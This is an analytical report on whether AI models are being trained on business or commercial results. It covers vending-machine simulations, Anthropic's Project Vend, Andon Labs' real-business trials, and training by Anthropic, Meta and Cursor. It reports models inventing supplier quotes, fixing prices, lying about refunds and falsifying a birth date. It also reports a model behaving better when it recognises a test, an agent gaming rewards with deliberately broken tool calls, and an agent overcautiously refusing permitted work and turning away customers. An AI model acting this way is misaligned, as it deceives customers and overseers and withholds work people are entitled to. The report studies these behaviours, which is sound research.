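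This matters if a developer ever uses such a simulation for training. The group-relative formula compares a model's attempts only with each other, so another model's honest profits wouldn't affect the result. An attempt that included the invented quote would score higher than honest but otherwise identical ones, and training would reinforce the lie even though it wasn't needed for a profitable year.

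### How much of this is the prompt?

The prompt tells the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, and states that nothing else will count. A new employee given these instructions might behave badly too. The simulation also has almost no consequences for cheating. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, with no clear penalty. This was fairly accurate for the simulation, but a real customer could leave a bad review or ask their bank to reverse the payment.

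So the trials show more about what models do when told to care only about money than about how they would treat a shop's customers under ordinary instructions. But the prompt can't fully explain the lying, because GPT-6 Astra didn't lie in the same simulation, and most people would understand "whatever it takes" to exclude fraud. Developers who reward a model for its final balance would give it much the same instruction, whatever they wrote in the prompt.

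It is unclear how much a rule against misconduct would help. In a benchmark of AI managers cited by TechRepublic, an explicit instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested, but on BAITBENCH a rule about valid methods made little difference.

### Models that recognise the test

Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that it was in a simulation. According to 新智元, it recalled the paper describing the benchmark, including that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a setting for how strongly customers react to price. It treated a supplier's closure as staged and customer complaints as test questions, and it suspected that the companies it dealt with were fake.

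It was partly right, since the designers did program suppliers to cheat and fail. But it ran its business timidly. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and it haggled weakly, paying 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It also had trouble keeping track of things. The company told its followers that reluctance to take risks only partly explained the poor score.

A model's conduct is also harder to interpret if it recognises that it is being tested. It might lie more freely because no real supplier can lose money, or behave better because it expects someone to check. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an example of the second effect in a different kind of test, where the model could take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was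 part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the research very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment.

Anthropic has looked for this more widely in the internal activity of its models during safety audits. It found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, and letting this affect a real choice, in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company doesn't say whether treating the situation as a test made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

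The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is therefore slightly ambiguous. Opus 5.5 may have become less prone to fixing prices, or better at detecting when it is being tested for price fixing. It still invented supplier quotes, which counts against the second explanation because a model that behaved better only when it detected a test would probably have stopped doing that too.

### Project Vend

Trials with real customers avoid some of these problems. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and named the agent Claudius. Claudius could search the web for products and email wholesalers or the people who restocked the fridge.

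Claudius lost money. Tungsten cubes became a craze in the office, and staff talked Claudius into selling them the cubes at well below cost. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company replaced the model behind Claudius, the AI agent running its shop, with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius also got better tools, which let it always see what it had paid for each item, look up suppliers in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before placing an order. By the end of this phase, the shop rarely had a week in which it lost money, and it had expanded to New York and London.

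Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure. When someone asked for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Previously, it had quoted a low price immediately. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. A second agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts and other custom goods, many of which made a decent profit.

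Claudius also got a boss, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more than discounts would have. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots.

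Claudius remained easy to fool. It and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When staff voted on a name for the AI chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that everyone in their part of the organisation had voted for it. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive.

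In both phases, Claudius was too generous with customers, whereas Opus 5 was too mean. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice" because its models were trained to be helpful. The company says it didn't train a model specifically to run a shop in either phase. Claudius may have behaved differently from Opus 5 in the vending simulation because it ran on older models, had different instructions, and served colleagues who could argue with it on Slack.

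The profits are real, but the business was sheltered. Claudius had customers in the building who already knew about it, and people delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. Staff also had to intervene in some of the situations described above.

### From the office to the high street

By August 2025, Andon Labs had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and technews reports that the best models could run such machines at a profit by the end of that year. The company has since moved on to businesses that have to compete for customers. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna, and a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona. Both were still losing money in September. Unlike the vending machines, they have to pay rent and human staff. Andon Labs says that both businesses improve with each new model and expects them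 to become profitable.

To try many more kinds of business, the company has opened a waiting list for outsiders to use Pion, the software behind these projects. Pion gives an agent an email address, a phone, a bank account, a web browser and a secure computer, and keeps it running for as long as the business lasts. The company admits that large numbers of unattended AI businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that good automatic monitoring has to be in place first.

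Bottleneck Labs' trial in September gave examples of such accidents. Besides the fake invoices from Qwen 3.8, the seven agents sent 2,797 spam emails. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and wrote to them so aggressively that one complained publicly. Most of the agents told their software to wait for most of the 72 hours, and one did so for more than 40 hours in a row. Bottleneck Labs reports that the seven agents earned nothing.

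### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In early December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of Make Me a Million-Bench, a larger trial with stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each came up with five business ideas and tried to make as much profit as possible from them. Each business ran on Pion and had $1,000 in starting capital, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments and a website. The model running it could create more agents to help. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

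The agents couldn't contact strangers to sell them things, which ruled out the spam of the September trial. They had to make refunds easy and deliver within 24 hours. They also had to sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

Every business lost money. The totals below combine Faisal's revenue figures with the sales and losses of each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

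| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $1,013 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra came first because it was the least active. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and made no sales. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and it requested human help 21 times, although the agents were supposed to work without it. It also applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers who were ready to pay.

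Fable found nearly all the customers. Its Rescheck Desk sold four energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, but lost $134. Same Day Funeral Programs took in $338 from two sales but lost $503, so it must have spent about $840, by far the most of the 15. Santa Picked Up had four customers and lost $177.

Neon was the most independent of the three and did tasks itself that the other models passed to a human. It was also the least honest. It twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable, which earned the most, refused to give a false birth date because that would be "a false statement about identity". Each model ran only five businesses, so this is weak evidence about whether honesty helps.

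The ranking shows how the group-relative formula can reward inaction. If the three average results had been three attempts by a single model, Astra's would have had an advantage of about +1.34, Fable's −0.29 and Neon's −1.05. Training on these results would have discouraged the only approach that regularly brought in customers.

### What three days can show

A new business usually has to spend money before it earns any. All 12 sales came through Google ads, which cost money from the first click, while returning customers, recommendations and ordinary search rankings take weeks or months to build. A 77-hour trial includes the early spending but misses most of the benefits it might have brought. It can't show which of the 15 businesses, if any, would have been profitable by spring, or whether a model would keep accurate accounts or continue to treat customers decently for a year.

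Five businesses per model is a small sample, and the season probably affected the results because some of the ideas depended on Christmas. The published losses are also too low, because they leave out the cost of running the models. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, running seven agents for 72 hours cost about $2,800, or $400 each. If the cost was similar here, it was larger than the published loss for 14 of the 15 businesses.

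The trial shows that a current model can think of a business, build it and find paying strangers within about three days. In September seven models had failed to earn a dollar, although they were different models working under different conditions. The trial also exposes a weakness in the vending simulation as a guide to real business. Customers in the simulation come to the machine by themselves, so the model only has to stock it well and set sensible prices, whereas a model that launches a new website has to attract customers. Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the simulation but made 11 of the 12 real sales.

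According to Faisal, the company concluded that leading models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Fable's figures partly support this. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Fable had matched that rate with the same spending and average sale, its revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698, and its five businesses together would have lost about $70, not counting computing costs.

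## Have models already been trained on business skills or commercial results?

Anthropic trained one of its Claude models in business skills, then dropped the training after finding that it contributed to dishonesty. Meta has trained a model to write advertisements that get more clicks, and the coding company Cursor trains its models on customers' responses to those models. The rewards Meta and Cursor have described are much narrower than a business's profit. Anthropic did not say in its disclosure what it had rewarded.

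### Opus 4.7's business training

The disclosure takes up a few sentences in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the long report on testing and safety that Anthropic published with the model in May 2026. Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench 2 and found that the model behaved better than other recent Claude models but made much less money.

Anthropic explained that its previous model, Opus 4.7, "had training that focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Adversarial agents are parties that try to cheat the model, like the dishonest suppliers in Vending-Bench. Anthropic then found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. It said it was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical.

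This is the most direct evidence that a leading developer has trained models on more than office documents. Negotiating prices and spotting dishonest suppliers are skills for running a business, and Anthropic wanted them enough to try again after its first attempt went wrong.

The disclosure doesn't show whether Anthropic has trained a model to make a profit. The company could have rewarded the final bank balance in a simulated business, which would be an open-ended profit objective. But it could also have rewarded a low price in a single negotiation, or used a rubric for sensible purchasing decisions. Anthropic refers to "training environments", which makes RL likely, but it doesn't say that the training used RL, and developers also use environments for imitation. It gives no figure for the amount of training and doesn't say whether it bought or built the environments.

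### Why did Opus 4.8 earn less?

The system card gives balances at two effort levels, which control how much a model reasons before it acts:

| Effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |

With the extra reasoning at maximum effort, Opus 4.7 had a higher balance, but Opus 4.8 had a much lower one. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that Opus 4.8 did poorly because it lost details from earlier in the run. At maximum effort, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run exceeds the limit, the older text has to be compressed and details get lost. Opus 4.8 needed this compression more than twice as often at maximum effort as at high effort. Andon Labs checked these counts, but its claim that the lost details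 caused the poor results is still a hypothesis.

Opus 4.8 at high effort used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, so comparing those two results largely removes the effect of excessive reasoning. The gap between them is $5,150, compared with $7,945 when both models ran at maximum effort. By this estimate, excessive reasoning explains about a third of the drop, and the missing training could explain up to two-thirds. The split is rough because each balance averages only a few runs. If the margins of error are similar to the $2,100 that Andon Labs gave for Opus 5, the $2,184 gap at high effort could be luck, but the $5,150 gap probably isn't.

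Opus 4.8's individual mistakes point to both causes. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", which alone lowered the average by about $1,800 if there were five runs. Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. One would expect a model to lose skill at bargaining and avoiding fraud without training in business and in dealing with cheats.

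Other mistakes look more like trouble with memory. Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept overlapping notes with names such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". Either cause could explain why it often left the machine mostly empty.

Outside the simulation, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. This is also consistent with the training having been removed, since a model with less practice against adversarial agents might well be easier to trick this way. But Anthropic may train against prompt injection separately.

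### Did the training cause the dishonesty?

Anthropic is better placed than anyone to answer this, because it can train copies of a model with and without a particular environment and compare them. But its explanation gave only a conclusion, with no experiment or measurements. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 probably differ in many other ways, so comparing their behaviour can't isolate the effect of one kind of training.

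The behaviour does fit Anthropic's account. Andon Labs had seen Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more capable Claude model, lie about paying refunds and use their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. It found nothing like this from Opus 4.8, which still fixed prices, but less often than the others. In one run it agreed to fix prices, raised those of its main drinks by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly".

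When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it seemed to do so out of fear of punishment. It skipped one offer to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules". In a similar situation, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. So the removal may have improved the model's conduct without restoring the reasons earlier models gave for behaving well.

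Anthropic named only Opus 4.7 as having had the business training, and only as an example, so Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview may or may not have had it. If they had similar training, their misconduct supports Anthropic's explanation. If they didn't, something else in Anthropic's training can produce the same misconduct.

Andon Labs reports that deceptive negotiation returned with Claude Fable 5, which came out less than two weeks after Opus 4.8. For example, the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Yet it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort level and finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Vending-Bench Arena. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels more than twice as often as Opus 4.8. It also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but that doesn't fully explain the difference in cartels, because a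 larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

Fable 5 was therefore dishonest but not especially good at business, and GPT-6 Astra later made far more money without lying. This suggests that Anthropic's plan to teach business skills without the dishonesty is at least possible.

Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended on how easily someone would detect the behaviour, not on how much harm it would do. Training could produce this pattern if graders caught outright fraud but missed a made-up quote. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one test.

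### What replaced it?

We can't tell from the later models' results whether Anthropic introduced its new training. In July, Opus 5 ended with a slightly higher balance than Opus 4.7, and TechRepublic reports that it fabricated bids from suppliers. In September, Opus 5.5 earned less and didn't collude, but it still invented quotes. Anthropic may have brought business training back in July and made it less likely to encourage misconduct by September. But general progress could also explain the higher balances, since other companies' models improved over the same months, and other safety training could explain the better behaviour.

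Progress on office work doesn't reliably predict commercial skill either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, the test of work across business applications, compared with 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 42.5% for Opus 5.5. Yet it did poorly in the vending simulation, so whatever made it better at updating records across several applications did not make it good at buying stock.

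The general descriptions of training in system cards are too broad to show whether a model was trained on business skills or commercial results. In the card for Fable 5, Anthropic describes a mix of public, private and AI-generated data followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", in nearly the same words it used for Opus 4.8. That description would be accurate whether or not the training included a simulated economy.

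### Meta's training on advertisement clicks

Meta published a much fuller account of training a model on a commercial result. Its advertising software suggests other versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can ignore the suggestions, edit them or choose several to run, and Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best. The first model behind this feature learned by imitating examples of rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then used RL to train a version called AdLlama to get more clicks.

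Meta already had suitable data, because advertisers had long tested several texts with the same image, title and target audience. If one text got a higher share of clicks than another, the difference probably had something to do with the wording. Jiang and colleagues turned these results into pairs, each with a better and a worse text, and trained a grader to score them. Under the standard formula for such graders:

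chance that text A beats text B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point higher than B, the grader predicts a 73% chance that A wins. The researchers also trained a grader to predict the click rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

They then used PPO, the older RL method, to train a 7-billion-parameter model against this grader. The quantity that the training increased was:

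grader's score − penalty for drifting from the original model − penalty for length

They added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. This may have been mild reward hacking, if the grader rated long ads higher than real customers would.

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only by imitation. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative increase of 6.7%. This estimate is imprecise, since the standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%.

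Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, though they didn't create more ads. This gave the delivery system more versions to choose from, which may have contributed to the higher click rate. If so, better text accounts for only part of the 6.7% increase.

Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to use purchases instead of clicks, but so few people who see an ad buy anything that the purchase data were too noisy. Their main results cover clicks and advertisers' use of the feature, but not purchases or the ads' accuracy. An exaggerated ad might get clicks from people who leave once they see the product, and the grader would still score it highly.

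Meta also trained AdLlama only once, on past data, so the model could learn to write more like ads that had already succeeded, but it couldn't try something new in its own ads and learn from the results.

### Cursor's training on customer responses

Cursor's Tab feature suggests edits as a programmer works, and the programmer can accept them by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Cursor announced that it had trained a new Tab model on programmers' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

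They explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model does best by suggesting nothing when its chance of being right is lower. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the edit.

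This kind of RL needs attempts from the current version of the model, because an old version's successes may be a poor guide to what the new one should change. Cursor therefore released each updated model to customers, collected their responses and trained again. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, which at 400 million requests a day is at least 25 million requests.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them, so they accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned not to make suggestions that programmers would reject. This helps programmers who find bad suggestions distracting, but it is much less than learning to do more valuable work.

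RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls the method the first successful case of improving a live service with online RL, which keeps training a model on its latest attempts.

In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Cursor takes billions of tokens of customer interactions, turns the customers' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In a comparison run on real customers, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the customer's code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

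Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing the task well. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the agent issued a broken tool command, so the model learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. It also learned to ask the customer a question instead of making a risky edit, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. If Cursor hadn't corrected this, the agent would have made fewer and fewer edits. Rewarding a model for a business's final balance can encourage inaction in the same way.

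Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating when it serves real customers than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will complain. This is true of mistakes that customers notice, but code with a hidden bug that appears six months later would still count as a success if the customer was happy that day, and most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour.

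### Winning over simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated customers to test whether training on customers' responses makes a model less honest, which Meta's and Cursor's main results don't show. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers said which they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played all the customers, each with a different life story.

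The researchers then trained the model to imitate the pitch that most customers had chosen and discarded the other. Like the group-relative RL described earlier, this makes successful behaviour more likely, though the method is different. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons. The researchers prompted the models to stay truthful.

Training used 1,024 products and testing used another 1,024. GPT-4o checked each pitch against the product description for misrepresentation. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After one kind of training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after the other it mentioned soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

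El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second set of simulated customers, defined by facts such as age, income and education instead of life stories. The full sales results are:

| Customers | Model | Learned from | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Misrepresentation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life stories | Qwen | Winning pitches | +0.1 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Life stories | Qwen | Pitches and reasons | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
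| Life stories | Llama | Winning pitches | +6.3 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Life stories | Llama | Pitches and reasons | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Demographic facts | Qwen | Winning pitches | +4.0 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Demographic facts | Qwen | Pitches and reasons | +7.8 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Demographic facts | Llama | Winning pitches | +8.8 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Demographic facts | Llama | Pitches and reasons | +7.1 | 2.4% | 3.6% |

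Misrepresentation rose in all eight cases, though in one the rise is too small to show after rounding. This supports the worry that training on sales encourages false claims. However, most of the increases are small, and they don't correspond to gains in sales. Qwen's rate rose by more than half in the first row, where it gained almost no sales, and barely changed in the sixth, where it gained a lot.

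The best-known version of the result, from El and Zou's abstract, is a little misleading. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. In the version with the 14% rise, the rate of deceptive marketing went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Even that difference is uncertain, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the trained and untrained models had the same rate.

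The last row of the table is stronger evidence, because every check of the trained model in that row found more misrepresentation than any check of the untrained one. But GPT-4o could also be wrong about individual pitches. It agreed with human reviewers on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but 20 pitches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2 or 3%, which is as high as most of the rates in the table.

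The training worked on real people too. Participants compared descriptions from the untrained Llama with descriptions from the version that had also learned customers' reasons. They said they would be more likely to buy from the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the gain with simulated customers, so a company could plausibly train a sales model without testing it on the public first.

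El and Zou ran similar experiments with election messages and social media posts. Training nearly tripled Qwen's rate of disinformation in posts, from 1.7% to 4.8%, but lowered Llama's from 7.8% to 5.5%. Across all the measures of bad behaviour, including those for sales, training reduced the rate in 2 of 20 comparisons with the life-story audience and in 7 of 20 with the demographic one. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales rose with both audiences, but election disinformation was unchanged on average with the demographic audience. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that a plain instruction to be truthful didn't stop the increases.

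The simulated customers judged the pitches without receiving the products, so they couldn't discover that the watch case wasn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou suggest that real users might reduce the problem by penalising false claims, but that would depend on when a company measured success. If it measured clicks or choices between two pitches, customers would not yet have had a chance to find out whether the claims were true.

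El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service. OpenAI rejected the job on election messages because it blocks training on such content, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

### How close is this to running a company?

All the published rewards cover a small part of what a business does:

| Model | What it decides | Source of the reward | Delay before the reward |
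|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | Wording of an ad | Grader trained on past clicks | Almost none |
| Cursor Tab | Whether to suggest an edit, and which one | Programmer's acceptance or rejection | Usually moments |
| Composer | How to carry out a coding request | Customer's response | Usually under an hour |
| El and Zou's models | Wording of a sales pitch | Simulated customers' choice | Almost none |
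| An agent running a company | Products, prices, suppliers, spending and strategy | Profit | Months or years |

In Meta's case, a person chooses the product, the price and the audience, and decides whether to use the text. AdLlama can't spend the proceeds or change the business to suit its ads. Its reward is open-ended in the limited sense that click rates can always be a little higher, but it can only raise them by rewriting ads. It is also a poor test of whether training a model to make money leads to power-seeking, because rewriting ads gives it almost no way to gain power. Opus 4.7 is more relevant because Anthropic gave the business training to a general-purpose model that customers could use as an agent in their own companies.

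A broader reward wouldn't necessarily make a model less honest. Profit over several years would reflect refunds, lost customers and legal costs, which a click rate leaves out. A developer that simulated these accurately might teach a model that cheating customers loses money. But the developer would also have to simulate competitors and regulators well enough that price-fixing was unprofitable, and even an accurate simulation would reward the kinds of dishonesty that are profitable in real life.

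Cursor's method would be hard to apply to the profit of real companies, because Tab gets millions of requests between updates, while a company produces one profit figure a year. A developer could instead reward earlier signs of success. Jiang and colleagues suggest doing this for other work, such as email campaigns, online product descriptions and customer support. For customer support, the reward might be the share of problems solved or customers' reported satisfaction.

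## What have companies said about AI agents that run companies?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked about handing his job to an AI, and Elon Musk has announced a software company with no human staff. The products that OpenAI and Musk's companies have released do much smaller tasks. The best-known statements describe what agents will do at work, not whether developers will reward models for a company's profit.

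### Tasks, management and reward

People tend to confuse three predictions: that agents will do most of a company's tasks, that agents will manage the company, and that developers will train models on the company's results.

At a firm that sells payroll software, agents might write the code, answer customers and send invoices while people decide what to build and what to charge. Agents would then do most of the tasks, but people would still manage the firm. If an agent also makes those decisions, sets the budgets and assigns the work, it manages the firm. In both cases, the AI developer could have trained the agent entirely on maths, code and office documents. Training on business results would instead mean using the firm's revenue or profit as the reward.

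Of the three predictions, only the one about training is about reward, and it doesn't depend on the other two. Claudius managed Anthropic's office shop, although Anthropic hadn't trained a model specifically to run a shop. Meta trained AdLlama on advertisement clicks but didn't have it manage anything.

### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a scale for measuring progress towards AI that outperforms people. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions, from a document that Bloomberg reproduced:

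| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions |
| 4 | Innovators | Help with invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organisation |

OpenAI's senior leaders created a scale to track how close AI is to human-level problem solving and considered it a work in progress, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving*. They expected agents at the third level to spend several days acting on a user's behalf. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the scale to the press, and Gulf News' *OpenAI develops system to track progress toward human-level AI* reports that the company planned to share it with investors.

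The definitions do not include dates. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, two months after the staff meeting, and has since sold agents such as ChatGPT Agent. An AI that can do the work of an organisation seems further off, because all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' November trial lost money. But that trial tested whether models could start a business in three days, which may be harder than running an established one.

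The top level is also vague. The work of an organisation could mean everything its staff produce, with people still in charge, or it could include management. The level describes an ability, so a company could own such an AI and never put it in charge of anything. The definition also doesn't specify how OpenAI would train it. Researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a five-level framework in November 2023, but its levels, such as "expert" and "superhuman", compare an AI's skill with a person's and don't refer to running a company.

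### Altman's AI chief executive

Altman went further in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen recorded on 17 October 2025 (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). He said it would be shameful if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". When Cowen assumed he meant only parts of the company, such as the finance department, Altman replied that he meant "the whole thing".

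Altman's only date for this was "someday". He described it as a thought experiment: imagine an AI that could run OpenAI much better than he does, work out what stands in its way, and organise the company accordingly. He was more specific when Cowen asked how long it would be before AIs ran 85% of a significant division, answering "some small single-digit number of years", which probably means before 2030. Neither explained what the 85% would measure, and if it is a share of tasks, people could still be making every important decision.

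Cowen also predicted that in about two and a half years, or around spring 2028, there would be billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AIs. Altman agreed, adding that the AI could be ready sooner but people might take much longer to get comfortable with it. This prediction is about how few employees a company needs, and even a company with one employee would still have a person in charge.

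Altman talked about an AI running all of OpenAI, but another of his answers is better evidence of what the company was doing at the time. He imagined replacing email and the messaging program Slack with agents that settle most matters among themselves and ask a person when necessary. Cowen asked how far OpenAI was from using something like this internally. "Very far", Altman said, and he suspected this was because the company hadn't tried, not because the models weren't good enough.

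In July 2026 he told another podcast that people "don't really want an AI CEO", because they want to know which person is responsible for a company's decisions. His view of public acceptance had hardly changed, since he had already told Cowen that people trust other people far more than they trust an AI. But he seemed to have changed his mind about ability. In October he thought AI might be "pretty good pretty soon" at most decisions, and by July he was describing a kind of judgement that AIs "seem to really deeply struggle with". The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* presents his July comments as a reversal, which seems accurate only for his view of AI's ability.

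### Macrohard

Musk announced Macrohard in a post on X on 22 August 2025. According to NDTV (2025), he called it a "purely AI software company" and argued that because companies such as Microsoft don't manufacture physical hardware, it should be possible to simulate them entirely with AI. This argument leaves out much of what a software company does, such as finding customers. Musk set no deadline, but he invited people to join his AI company, xAI, and help build Macrohard.

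SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. That month, after two of its co-founders left, Musk reorganised xAI into four areas. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists them as Macrohard, coding, video, and the Grok chatbot and voice product.

Invezz's *Musk unveils Tesla xAI project Macrohard to emulate software companies* (2026) describes the two-part system that Musk explained on 11 March. Grok acts as a high-level "navigator", and an agent developed by Tesla, Musk's car company, watches live video of a computer screen and operates the keyboard and mouse. Musk wrote that "in principle" this could emulate entire companies. His explanation covers how an AI would use office software to do the tasks inside a company, but gives much less detail about how it would decide what the company should do.

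Within days, xAI had reportedly paused Macrohard. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, writes that the pause came after the project's leader, Toby Pohlen, left weeks after taking over. By then nine of Musk's 11 co-founders had left xAI, and Musk said he was rebuilding the company "from the foundations up".

Macrohard was still in the prospectus SpaceX filed in May, before selling shares to the public. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) quotes SpaceX describing it as a platform for work "from coding and product development to management and entire business processes". In June, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defined Macrohard as a platform in development that would "create a fully AI-operated software company". But SpaceX had disclosed in May that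 the project was in the "very early stages", and that it and Tesla hadn't settled the financial terms or who would own the intellectual property.

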